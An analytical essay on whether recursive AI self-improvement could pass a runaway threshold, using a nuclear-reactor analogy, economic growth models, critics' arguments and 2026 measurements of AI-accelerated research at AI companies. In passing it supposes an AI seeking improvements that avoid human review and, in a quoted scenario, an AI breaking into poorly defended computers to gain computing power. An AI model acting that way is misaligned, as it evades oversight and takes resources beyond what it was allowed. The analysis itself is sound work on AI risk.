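Pesce proposed that slow steps in AI development play the role of delayed neutrons. Training runs take months, chip factories take three or four years to build, and power supplies take longer. In well-run projects, people also have to approve changes to the AI's goals and to the tests it must pass. Together these delays keep the process slow enough for institutions to respond.

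Pesce first calls the training and construction times physical facts that no cleverness inside the loop can shorten. He later writes that every source of delay is contingent, not fixed by any law of nature. The later statement is closer to the truth, though some delays would be much harder to remove than others.

Building a chip factory is probably the hardest step to speed up, since it involves pouring concrete, installing machines and waiting for suppliers. But AI may not need new factories for some time. It can find algorithms that get more out of existing chips, or its owners can rent more of them. The wait for new factories slows the process only if the improvements available without them are too few to keep it going. Forethought calls an explosion that needs only better software a software intelligence explosion, and adds that if software were not enough, better chip designs made in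 existing factories might be.

Training runs are easier to shorten. If researchers find a method that needs half as much computing, they can train the same model in half the time. Ord discusses a case in which each model speeds up the training of the next, and he expects the training time to stop falling at some limit. A laboratory can also use the saved computing to train a bigger model in the same time as before. The length of a training run is therefore partly a business decision, and a company in a hurry could choose a shorter one. Pesce mentions the more drastic possibility that researchers are building systems that improve while in use. Such systems wouldn't have to wait for the next training run.

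AI can plan experiments and write the code for them much faster than people can, but the experiments still take time to run. Suppose a cycle consists of six months of planning and coding, three months of experiments and three months of training. If AI makes the planning and coding ten times faster, the cycle shrinks from 12 months to 6.6. Even if planning and coding were instant, the cycle would still take six months. To get much below that, AI has to make the experiments quicker, perhaps by testing ideas on small models, or run fewer of them, perhaps by making better guesses about which ideas will work.

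Human approval is the easiest delay for companies to remove, since doing so takes no new technology. Pesce expects competition to push them to remove it, because each approval takes time and a rival might skip it. It is also the only one of these delays that people can lengthen at will. Ord mentions enforced pauses and monthly limits on capability gains as possible rules, and suggests requiring the leading laboratories to report their generation times.

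A fixed delay of this kind has more effect on shorter cycles. A compulsory month of review would make a one-year cycle about 8 percent longer, but it would make a one-week cycle more than five times as long. It would also limit any loop that required it to at most 12 cycles a year, which by Ord's theorem rules out singular growth in that loop. But a pile stays slow only while its prompt neutrons cannot sustain the reaction on their own. Similarly, the review would have to cover enough of the quick improvements that the rest had a k below one, and an AI seeking the fastest way to improve would have a reason to look for improvements that avoid review.

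## Whether the factor passes one and stays there

Fermi's crew could treat the pile's k as fixed during its half-watt run. In a larger reactor or a bomb, the reaction itself changes k. Uranium-238 captures more neutrons as it heats up, so a hot reactor usually has a lower k than a cold one. Fission also uses up fuel and leaves fragments, some of which absorb neutrons, so operators gradually withdraw the control rods and eventually load new fuel. In a bomb, heat makes the core expand within about a millionth of a second, so more neutrons escape and k falls below one. The Hiroshima bomb destroyed the city even though less than 2 percent of its uranium split before the reaction died out.

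AI research would also change its own k, and could raise or lower it. Every good idea an AI finds leaves one fewer to find, and the remaining ones are probably harder. But the idea may also make the AI better at finding them. The premise that capability raises k above one and keeps it there depends on which effect is stronger, and the critics' best arguments are about this question.

### Adding fuel

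Yudkowsky's *Hard Takeoff* (2008) gives an example of how k might rise. An AI running on a thousand processors needs fifty years to make the changes it has already planned, so it looks stalled to its developers. Then it gets ten thousand times as much computing power, by renting it or breaking into poorly defended computers. Even if this makes it only ten times faster at improving itself, the fifty years become five. Each later improvement also runs on all the new hardware, so it helps more with the next one. Yudkowsky compares this to adding uranium to a pile. Neutrons cause fissions as before, but each has more uranium to pass through, so k can rise from below one to above one.

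Yudkowsky makes a similar point about companies in a footnote to his 2013 paper. Paying a million dollars to improve every process by 1 percent is a terrible investment for a company worth ten million, but a great one for a company worth a billion. In the same way, better algorithms and more hardware each increase the benefit of the other.

This is a good reason to think k could rise, but a weaker reason to think it would stay high. A sudden supply of hardware helps once, while good ideas may keep getting scarcer. Economists compare the two effects using a model in which the current level of capability determines how fast it grows.

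### The growth exponent

In the standard model, A stands for capability and c for a constant that sets the pace:

rate of improvement = c × A^p

When A doubles, the rate of improvement is multiplied by 2^p. If p is one, the rate also doubles, so each doubling of A takes the same time and growth is exponential. If p is above one, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and if p is below one, each takes more.

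*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* explains where p might come from. Recent work on self-improving AI often starts from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how research improves technology:

rate of improvement = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

L is the amount of research labour and δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ, which is at most one, accounts for the chance that two teams make the same discovery and for the extra time large groups spend coordinating. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only 52 percent faster.

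The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas become to find, an effect economists call fishing out. If β is 0.5, each doubling of A makes the next 1 percent improvement 41 percent harder.

While humans do the research, a better AI does not automatically mean more researchers. If AI does the research, it does. Let A measure the efficiency with which AI uses computing power, and let C be the computing power available. Research labour is then C × A, and putting that in place of L gives

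rate of improvement = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

So p = 1 + λ − β when computing power is fixed. It exceeds one exactly when λ is greater than β, or equivalently when λ/β is greater than one.

That ratio is r, the number of doublings of efficiency that each doubling of research input buys. To see why, consider what it takes to keep A growing at a constant percentage rate. Each doubling of A makes the next improvement 2^β times as hard, while each doubling of labour makes progress 2^λ times as fast. One doubling of labour is therefore enough for λ/β doublings of A. (When labour grows exponentially, cumulative research input doubles as often as labour does, so either can serve as the input.)

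p and r cross one at the same point, but they are different numbers. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, p is 1.1 and r is 1.2. If λ is 0.2 and β is 0.1, p is still 1.1 but r is 2.

### Doublings as neutrons

The ratio r behaves much like the k of a uranium pile, with doublings of research labour in place of neutrons. Suppose people double the computing power available to AI once a year. This doubles research labour. If r is 0.5, the extra labour produces half a doubling of efficiency, which is itself half a doubling of labour, which produces another quarter, and so on. The total is

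1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2

New computing power acts as the external source, and feedback multiplies its growth rate by 1/(1 − r), the same formula as for stray neutrons in a subcritical pile. If computing power doubles once a year, then once growth has settled, research labour doubles twice a year at an r of 0.5 and ten times a year at an r of 0.9. At an r of one or more, the feedback series has no finite sum, and growth keeps accelerating.

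This gives the analogy a firmer basis than counting individual improvements, because a doubling is a clear unit and the model already allows for later doublings being harder. It also shows how the software and chip loops that Forethought describes could together push the total past one. If each doubling of research labour led to 0.6 doublings of software efficiency and 0.5 doublings of computing power, the total would be 1.1, so the two loops could sustain themselves together even though neither could alone.

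The resemblance is imperfect because AI keeps its abilities. With r below one and no new computing power, capability keeps rising, but its percentage growth rate falls towards zero.

### How soon the threshold shows

With A starting at 1 and c equal to 1, the model gives these times:

| Gain in capability | Time at p = 0.9 | Time at p = 1 | Time at p = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
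| 10-fold | 2.6 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| 1,024-fold | 10 | 6.9 | 5.0 |
| About a million-fold (20 doublings) | 30 | 13.9 | 7.5 |
| About a billion-fold (30 doublings) | 70 | 20.8 | 8.75 |
| Infinite | never | never | 10 |

When p is 0.9, the solution is A = (1 + 0.1t)^10, which grows forever, but at a percentage rate that keeps falling. When p is 1.1, the solution is A = 1/(1 − 0.1t)^10, which becomes infinite when t reaches 10.

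Growth on the two sides of the threshold differs greatly in the long run but looks almost the same at first. The first doubling takes 0.67 time units on one side and 0.72 on the other. Even after a tenfold gain, the times differ from the exponential case by only about a tenth. Telling the two sides apart would require measuring AI's progress much more precisely than anyone can now. It would be harder still if p changed over time, since these figures assume it stays constant.

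The critics' arguments are mostly about what p is, and whether it would fall.

### Chess and the choice of scale

Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton University, gives the lowest estimate. In a January 2018 post on CITP Blog, he pointed out that exponential growth need not be explosive, since a savings account paying 1 percent interest also grows exponentially. He then argued that AI's improvement might not even be exponential.

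Felten's evidence was computer chess. A player with an Elo rating 100 points above an opponent's should win about 64 percent of the time. The ratings of the best programs rose in nearly a straight line for more than thirty years, while computing power and algorithm performance grew exponentially. If designing AI is like chess, he argued, exponentially more intelligence brings only steady gains in the ability to design the next machine. He modelled this by making the rate of improvement proportional to the logarithm of intelligence. Raising intelligence from 1,000 to a million would then only double the speed of improvement, and intelligence would grow barely faster than linearly. In the standard model this corresponds to a p not far above zero. At a p of exactly zero, a 1,024-fold gain takes 1,023 time units, compared with 6.9 at a p of one.

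Felten admitted that nobody can know whether designing machines is like chess, but he found it very plausible. His evidence depends heavily on the choice of scale. As *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out, an Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure, the odds of winning. A 100-point lead gives odds of about 1.8 to 1, and a 1,000-point lead more than 300 to 1. If a program gains the same number of points each year, its odds of beating a fixed opponent therefore grow exponentially. The same thirty years of chess fit a p of zero when progress is measured in Elo points and a p of one when it is measured in odds.

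Neither scale can be used to predict what happens when AI does research, because a machine's odds of winning a game do not show how much it speeds up the design of the next machine. Defining A as efficiency avoids this problem but leaves out any gain from smarter researchers, so the model may understate how fast AI could improve.

Yudkowsky explained the chess results differently. *Hard Takeoff* discusses a reader's observation that human players seem to gain rating points in proportion to the time they spend studying, whereas a search program needs exponentially more computing. Yudkowsky thought this was because Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, searched through possible moves, while Kasparov looked for patterns in the game. On this view, poor returns come from a crude method, and an AI that understood its own design would do better. This is plausible, but it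 shows only that returns can differ between methods, not that an AI would find methods of redesigning itself that have good returns.

### Steady growth and rare changes

Hanson relied on economic history instead. People have reinvested their discoveries for centuries, and technologies constantly improve one another. In the debate that Hanson and Yudkowsky later published as a book, Hanson described how a group of tools can enter a "storm" of mutual improvement. These storms usually end quickly. He counted no more than three in human history that had a large and lasting effect on the growth rate of the world economy.

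Part of Hanson's explanation is that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few brilliant ones, and the small ones accumulate in a large community of builders and users. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes another part, which is that the economy's doubling time has been fairly steady because a typical innovation is tiny compared with the whole economy.

Even so, Hanson thought another change to a faster rate of growth was perhaps overdue. Yudkowsky quotes a 2008 post in which Hanson listed four earlier changes, which came with animal brains, humans, farming and industry, and suggested that the next might bring a doubling time of between a week and a month. Hanson later considered AI the most likely cause. History therefore gives him little reason to rule out a great acceleration, but a better reason to doubt that one AI improving itself in isolation would cause it.

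Jones's equation gives another reason for caution about this history. In it, growth slows if the number of researchers is fixed. Growth stays exponential because the number of researchers keeps growing, and this works for almost any values of λ and β. Steady growth in the past is therefore compatible with values that would make growth explosive if better technology itself supplied more researchers.

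Something like this may have happened before modern times. According to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the economist Michael Kremer found that over the last million years the human population's growth rate was roughly proportional to its size. More people had more ideas, and the resulting technology could feed more people, so growth accelerated for a very long time.

Human population growth also stopped accelerating. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, cites a 1960 model that predicted an infinite human population by 2026. The actual population is a little over eight billion, and a 2019 United Nations projection has it levelling off at around eleven billion by 2100. The loop weakened when people grew richer and began having fewer children. AI owners need not stop buying chips in the same way, but the example shows that a real loop can run above the threshold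 for a long time and then drop below it for a reason missing from the original equation.

AI Impacts argues more broadly from experience that positive feedback loops are common, but very few move fast enough and far enough to dominate the world. Someone who expects AI to be an exception therefore needs more evidence than the existence of a loop. This is a reasonable starting point, but most loops improve only a small part of what drives them. A better computer mouse, for example, helps only a little in designing the next one. AI that can do most of AI research would be an unusual case, so the general record is weaker evidence about it. AI Impacts would change its assessment if quantitative models of the loop pointed to very fast growth.

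### When ideas get harder to find

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond without putting any fish back. The easy fish are caught first, and each later catch takes longer. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research produced more than forty drugs approved by American regulators. By the 2000s, the same amount produced less than one. Rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60 percent between 1971 and 1991, yet crop yields grew 15 percent more slowly.

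His most relevant example is computer chips. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, but the productivity of the research behind it fell eighteen-fold. The industry kept up the pace only by devoting far more people and money to the research.

Thorstad allows that AI could keep track of a large body of knowledge more easily than people can. But he argues that fishing out is a feature of the research problem, whoever is working on it, so even a cleverer researcher faces the same hard discoveries once the easy ones are gone.

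This is a strong argument against assuming that each improvement will be as easy as the last. It does not show that r is below one, because the standard model already includes the effect in β. Thorstad acknowledges that some models of explosive growth include it too.

The chip figures show that runaway growth can occur even while research productivity falls. Over forty-three years, the number of transistors doubled about 21 times, while the research effort needed to keep up that pace grew eighteenfold, or just over four doublings. Each doubling of effort therefore came with about five doublings of transistors. If an AI industry got a return like that on its own research and put all the gains into more research labour, it would be far above the threshold even though its ideas were becoming eighteen times harder to find. Chips are not AI software, however, and this figure is not an estimate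 of the ratio for software.

Thorstad has other arguments that would apply even after a period of very good returns, one of which concerns bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a process can speed up without limit but the last tenth cannot speed up at all, the whole process can never become more than ten times faster. Making the first nine-tenths ten times faster makes the whole process only 5.3 times faster, and making them a hundred times faster makes it 9.2 times faster. In the growth model, the effective value of λ falls towards zero as more and more AI labour is held up by the same slow step.

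Physics and cost also limit a loop that depends on shrinking transistors. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, packing them more densely generates more heat, and new chip factories cost billions of dollars. These limits matter less to a loop that improves software, where nobody knows how close today's algorithms are to the best possible ones.

Yudkowsky thought there was a lot of room above human intelligence. Most people can't multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads, and he found it extraordinary that people can write software with brains that evolved for such different work. That much room makes it unlikely that progress would stop right at the human level, but it doesn't determine p, because there may be no quick way to make those improvements.

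Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. A survey he cites found that exponential increases in computing brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reserve modelling. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, and he doubts that anyone would call computers 33 million times more intelligent. He invited believers in an intelligence explosion to name a better measure of intelligence that shows exponential growth.

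*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* mentions one such measure, METR's measure of task length, which has grown exponentially or perhaps faster in recent years. But Ord warns that this figure could become infinite without AI being better than people at everything, since it would mean only that the AI never failed at the kinds of task in the test. As in the dispute over Elo ratings, the growth rate depends on what people choose to measure.

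Much of Thorstad's case is about duration. He argues that a few good early results cannot establish that AI will keep accelerating until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Chalmers, for example, had supported the proportionality thesis by comparing Alan Turing, who designed a computer, with an average person, who could not have done so. Thorstad replied that this comparison covers only one point, near the birth of computing, when few of the easy discoveries had been made. He also noted that some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers. Both objections are sound, but the factor could still stay above one for a shorter period, which might be long enough to matter.

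### The width of the keyhole

Yudkowsky's main reply to those who expected smooth growth was the keyhole argument, that smooth growth would require exactly the right law of diminishing returns. His December 2008 post "Recursive Self-Improvement", in the collection by Hanson and Yudkowsky, compares two ways of using a bond that pays $10 a year. Someone who spends the interest has received $30 after three years, and the total grows linearly. Someone who buys more bonds with the interest connects the output to the input, which changes the growth from linear to exponential.

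Yudkowsky then applied this to history. Natural selection worked on brains at a roughly constant pace, and brains improved at a steady or slightly rising rate. Human brains then stayed about the same while people accumulated knowledge, and technology grew exponentially or faster. An AI could also redesign its own mind, so he thought it would be very strange if its progress followed another curve that looked reasonable to people.

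*Hard Takeoff* mocks as a fairy tale the law of diminishing returns needed for intelligence to rise gently. Returns would have to fall in just the right way, with bumps in just the right places. Anyone proposing such a law would also have to explain why intelligence ran out of easy improvements near the human level and not far above it.

The growth model supports part of this argument. Growth stays exponential forever only if p is exactly one. A value chosen at random would almost certainly be higher or lower, and growth with p above one eventually becomes completely different from growth with p below one.

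In the worked example, a 1,024-fold gain takes 6.9 time units when p is one. The range of p that gives a time between half and twice as long is fairly wide, from about 0.82 to 1.23. For a billion-fold gain, the range is about 0.94 to 1.08, only a third as wide. The need to fine-tune p is therefore a serious problem for anyone who expects growth to stay close to exponential over an enormous gain, but not for someone who expects a few years of fairly smooth progress. A 1,024-fold gain in AI's ability to do research would already transform the world, so the more modest prediction covers a lot of what people want to know.

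In the model, AI capability grows even below the threshold. At a p of 0.9, AI becomes a thousand times more capable in ten time units. Something else has to stop the growth, such as a bottleneck or a hardware limit.

Adding computing power from outside further widens the range of r that gives steady growth. If people keep adding chips at a steady percentage rate, any r below one eventually gives steady exponential growth. At an r of 0.3, it is about 1.4 times as fast as the growth in chips, and at 0.8 it is five times as fast. Hanson's steadily growing economy may have worked this way, with a growing population in place of the chips. The smooth growth continues as long as the outside supply keeps growing steadily.

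The keyhole can also be understood in terms of speed. A commenter on *Hard Takeoff* objected that the growth constant in the bond equation can take any value, and that no particular value separates fast growth from slow. This is mathematically true. In the worked example, when p is one, a thousandfold gain takes about seven weeks if the time unit is a week and almost seven centuries if it is a century. Whether people could keep up with the growth at the start depends on c, while p affects how the growth changes.

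In the discussion, Yudkowsky similarly argued that an AI would probably improve either so slowly that it seemed stuck or so fast that it seemed to explode. He compared improvement on a human timescale to a comfortable temperature, which is rare in a universe that is mostly far too hot or far too cold.

If c could take any value, this would be a good bet. But another commenter answered that AI is tied to the human timescale at the start, because people do the work of improving it, perhaps for many years, and it then depends on the human economy for parts. This objection is strong because AI takes over a process already running at human speed, so its initial pace isn't a random draw from every possible speed. How quickly it leaves that pace behind depends on p and on how short its cycles can become.

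### What hominid evolution suggests

Yudkowsky's best evidence that p is high comes from human ancestors, whose evolution does not seem to have slowed down as their brains improved.

Yudkowsky also argued from the energy use of the human brain, which is about 20 percent of the body's total. If a mutation lets the brain do the same thinking with less energy, natural selection can favor either a smaller brain that uses less energy or a brain of the same size that does more thinking. Human brains grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, but they should have shrunk as they became more efficient if extra thinking had been worth little. He concluded that better brain "software" had made extra brain tissue more valuable, much as cheaper electric light can lead people to spend more on lighting. This resembles a rising k, since one kind of improvement increased the return on another.

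*The Curve of Capability* argues that gains in ability generally require exponential increases in resources, in nature as well as in technology. It concedes that human evolution is one spectacular exception. Over five or six million years, the brains of human ancestors grew only about threefold, but their abilities grew far more than that.

To forecast from this history, Yudkowsky imagined "folding in" the curve. Evolution worked on intelligence from outside at a steady pace, whereas an AI would work on itself at a pace that depends on its intelligence. Here too he expected either stagnation or a breakthrough.

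Suppose intelligence rises in proportion to the total work done to improve it, and the AI does this work at a rate proportional to its intelligence. Intelligence then grows exponentially, and p is exactly one. If intelligence instead rises as the 1.5 power of total work, p is 1.33, and if it rises as the 0.9 power, p is 0.89.

Yudkowsky read the evolutionary record as linear or moderately better than linear, which would make p one or somewhat more. This supports him against anyone who expects a fizzle. But it is a problem for the keyhole argument, because a roughly linear curve, fed back into itself, gives roughly exponential growth, which he considered very unlikely. The fossil record is also far too imprecise to distinguish an exponent of 0.9 from one of 1.1.

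He also saw the gap between humans and chimpanzees as a hint that general intelligence has a threshold, and added that human culture became much more sophisticated within a few tens of thousands of years. Perhaps general intelligence was almost useless until a few last changes completed it. *Hard Takeoff* calls this only a light suggestion. The two species have been separate for millions of years, long enough for many changes to add up, and the history of brains might have no bearing on AI.

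AI Impacts objects that natural selection favoured animals that did well physically and socially in the short term, not ones that could do physics or build spacecraft. By that short-term measure, it is unclear that early humans were much better than their ancestors. The jump appears when people judge both species by activities that selection had not favoured.

AI developers deliberately improve useful abilities. If evolution had selected for science and engineering all along, animals with chimpanzee-sized brains might have been only somewhat worse than humans at both. AI Impacts also suggests that humans may owe much of their success to groups. Language lets people share discoveries, so a human society can improve enormously without its members becoming smarter.

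This counter-reply greatly weakens the case for a threshold in ability, because it explains the apparent jump without one. It weakens the claim about returns less. Whatever evolution was selecting for, modest changes to a brain did make science and engineering possible, and AI developers might find something similar, either gradually or all at once.

The role of groups also points to a part of human history that does resemble a pile. Knowledge is lost when people die without passing it on, much as neutrons are lost when they escape the pile. If each discovery leads on average to less than one new discovery before people forget it, a culture stays simple however long it lasts. Slightly better memory or language can let knowledge accumulate. Yudkowsky wrote that human knowledge feeds on itself with a k above one while brains stay roughly constant. If so, humans may have passed a threshold,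 but a cultural one, and AI systems that learn from human writing started above it.

### How long is long enough

If p does exceed one, the critics' remaining hope is that it soon falls back, as k does in an exploding bomb. But a bomb's reaction speeds up as long as k is above one, so it is fastest when k returns to one.

In the growth model, a limited period with p above one can also have effects that last well beyond it. If p is 1.1 until capability has risen 1,024-fold, and 0.9 from then on, the first stage takes five time units and ends with AI improving at twice its original percentage rate. The next 1,024-fold gain also takes only five units, even though returns are now below the threshold, because it begins at the higher rate. By the end of that gain, the percentage rate has fallen back to where it started, and AI is about a million times more capable than at the start.

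A ceiling would end growth more firmly. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord models this by subtracting a term that is negligible when A is small and grows faster than the rest of the equation. The ceiling might come from the laws of physics, the limits of silicon chips or neural networks, a shortage of training data, or flaws in the AI that began the process. A system might also become too complicated to improve itself. Some of these limits are probably far above human ability, and others could be close to it.

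Ord also points out that, without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve, no measurement over a limited range can prove or rule out an explosion, because returns further along may be much better or worse. Returns above one are limited evidence for an explosion, and returns below one are limited evidence against it. The trend in the returns also matters. A laboratory that measured a p of 1.1 for a year would know that its AI had been improving faster and faster, but not how many doublings remained.

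## What measurements of AI research show

The growth model allows any value of r, so only data can show which side of the threshold AI research is on. By late 2026 several groups had measured how fast AI was improving and how much of the research it was doing. Their figures put some limits on r and k, though most are not estimates of either.

### The two histories behind r

Since r is the number of doublings of software efficiency per doubling of research input, estimating it requires historical data on both. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured efficiency for pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text from a large collection of documents. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building a model and a public collection of training text. They trained small models using different combinations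 of recipe and text, then tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At a fixed training budget, better text made training 12 times as efficient over the six years, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient.

If the gains from recipes and better text multiply, efficiency rose about 44-fold, or 5.5 doublings, of which the recipes account for only 1.9. If research input grew 16-fold (four doublings) over the same years, then r, the number of efficiency doublings per doubling of research input, is about 1.4 if better text counts as a product of research and about 0.5 if it doesn't.

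Training text has improved partly because researchers found better ways to filter web pages, and AI could help invent such methods. Collecting more pages also helped, but AI can do less there because the supply depends on what people have written.

The 16-fold figure is an assumption, and research input is harder to measure than efficiency. Laboratories keep much of their staffing and experiments private, and the number of researchers may grow at a different rate from their pay or their published papers. If research input grew 64-fold instead, the higher estimate of r would fall from 1.4 to 0.9.

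Small experiments can also miss algorithms that help only in very large models. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers it possible that much progress depends on such algorithms. If so, past research has achieved more than small experiments show, but AI researchers with a fixed supply of chips might make much less progress, because they could never train models large enough for the next algorithms to work.

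### How much faster Anthropic's models improve

The most direct evidence on feedback comes from one company, Anthropic. A small team from METR spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining whether AI was speeding up research there. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), the team used test results for released and unreleased models, records of computing and staffing, staff surveys, and interviews with about 15 employees.

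The team concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on the method of analysis, and it drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. The team was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, but thought other causes had mattered more in late 2025.

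Outsiders can't check the 80 percent figure. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's team had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations. The doubling is therefore better supported than the explanation for it.

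AI progress can speed up without AI systems helping with the research. Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the original index, found an acceleration on three of four measures of AI ability around the time developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The fourth measure, a set of machine-learning tasks, showed no acceleration. Models had only five attempts and no outside tools on these tasks, conditions that recent training had not focused on. A new training method can therefore sharply accelerate progress on most measures while some abilities continue to improve at their old rate.

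### How much faster the researchers work

Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling researchers' speed, and Cotra (2026) works out how much more in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

Overall capability depends on training compute as well as algorithms. If each had supplied half of the earlier progress and compute grew no faster than before, algorithmic progress would have to triple for overall progress to double. If algorithms had supplied two-thirds, algorithmic progress would have to be 2.5 times as fast. Allowing for uncertainty about how much of the acceleration comes from AI, Cotra uses a range of two to three.

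Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, and computing for experiments is fixed, algorithmic progress is proportional to the square root of labour. Making progress two to three times as fast would then require labour to be four to nine times as productive. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so productivity must keep rising to hold the new pace. Cotra's rough guess is that researchers would currently need to be ten times as productive, each doing ten days' work in a day.

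Anthropic's staff informally report an approximately 12-fold speed-up. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because people are bad at estimating how much AI helps them. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier survey of Anthropic employees and found that it provided little evidence about overall risk. The survey's faults included a small sample and coarse answer options, and METR's earlier research had shown that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get.

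Code output can be counted without relying on people's opinions, but it is an uncertain measure of research progress. Anthropic's engineers add eight times as much code as they used to, and Kwa, a researcher at METR, argued in July that this implies a more than twofold speed-up from coding agents alone. If coding is half of a researcher's work, the other half is unchanged, and output is proportional to the square root of the amount of code, then eight times the code gives 2.8 times the research. This assumes the extra code is worth writing. One reader of Kwa's argument reported that AI let people test more product ideas, but that good ideas turned up about as often as before. Others at METR also disagreed with Kwa.

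Records of finished tasks give a less dramatic picture. According to OpenAI figures reported in Huxiu's *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026), an article on a Chinese business and technology site, the company's agents completed 23 percent of two-to-four-hour tasks without help in March 2026 and 46 percent in October. That is rapid improvement, but a person still had to step in on more than half of the tasks in October.

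Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared two estimates of the longest tasks that AI can complete with 80 percent success, one extrapolated from benchmarks and the other based on real work inside AI companies, including the data in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). The benchmark estimate was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolation predicted.

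This matters for the METR result because the doubling was measured on well-defined tasks with clear answers, whereas much of research consists of deciding what to try. If AI improves mainly at well-defined tasks, its progress would help the next round of research less than the index's rapid rise suggests.

### The dispute over computing power for experiments

The same evidence can support very different views of the loop, depending on how much AI research relies on experiments. A shortage of computing power for experiments could keep r below one even if AI supplied unlimited labour.

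Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argued that METR had credited AI with too much. A company whose researchers suddenly work faster has a strong reason to buy them more computing for experiments, since otherwise their extra ideas would wait in a queue. Tadepalli used a model by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, in which

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

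Ten times the labour makes progress 3.5 times as fast if computing stays the same, and ten times as fast if computing also grows tenfold. After allowing for the extra computing, Tadepalli put AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration below 50 percent. METR's finding about training compute doesn't settle what that share is, because a company can expand its experiments faster than its main training runs.

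The exponent also changes how to interpret past estimates of r, because laboratories were adding researchers and computing together. If doubling both produced 1.4 doublings of efficiency, doubling labour alone would produce only 0.55 × 1.4, or about 0.8. A loop that improves software on a fixed stock of chips could therefore sustain itself only if the historical r exceeded about 1.8.

A good reply to this calculation is that more efficient algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. Each doubling of efficiency then doubles both inputs, and the full 1.4 applies. This works if researchers can learn what they need from small models, but not if they have to test ideas on models as large as the best existing ones, because a laboratory that uses the saved compute for larger models can't run any more tests than before.

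Economists also disagree about whether labour can replace computing without limit. In Greenblatt's model, labour can always replace computing, but at a worsening rate. Davidson finds it plausible that a shortage of computing would cap progress at several times today's pace. For example, if one-fifth of the work can't go any faster, the total speed-up can't exceed five times.

| Speed-up of research labour | Speed-up of progress in Greenblatt's model | Speed-up of progress with a cap of five |
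|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 3.5 | 3.6 |
| 100 | 13 | 4.8 |
| 1,000 | 45 | 5.0 |

The two models produce almost the same result at a tenfold labour speed-up, which is roughly where Cotra places Anthropic. The measurements made so far therefore can't distinguish between them, even though the loop can keep accelerating in one model and stops in the other.

Davidson reached a similar conclusion by dividing the loop into three links. Better models supply more research labour, more labour adds to total research effort, and more effort produces better models. Anthropic's experience led Davidson to think the first link was much stronger than expected, because two years' worth of progress on the index had apparently produced a great deal of extra labour. That experience was also evidence against the extreme view that labour barely helps without faster growth in computing, but overall it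 only slightly raised Davidson's estimate of the second link. The third link looked a bit stronger, because some of the progress in late 2025 seems to have come more easily than before.

The links multiply, so a weak one can cancel the others. If each doubling of a model's ability led to two doublings of labour, each doubling of labour to 0.3 doublings of effort, and each doubling of effort to 1.5 doublings of ability, then each doubling of ability would lead to only 0.9 further doublings. Even if AI did little of the work at Anthropic, the faster progress there implies that research became more productive, unless hiring or the growth in experiment compute also sped up a lot. Higher productivity would strengthen the third link, from effort to ability.

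METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Davidson notes that METR was not confident about this and that Anthropic redacted its analysis of several bottlenecks. Davidson thought accelerating progress had become more likely but "could still go either way", which seems about right. Even with Tadepalli's lower share, the extra chips can still be part of a feedback loop. If Anthropic buys them because AI has made its researchers more productive, they belong to a wider loop that includes the company's spending, though not to one confined to software.

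### OpenAI's loss record

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that AI companies track how well their models predict unseen text before any further training. The measure is called loss, or log-perplexity, and lower is better. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, a loss of 0.99 means the model gave the correct next piece of text a typical probability of about 37 percent, and a loss of 0.76 means about 47 percent.

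OpenAI tested 13 of its models on some of its own code that it had kept out of their training data. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

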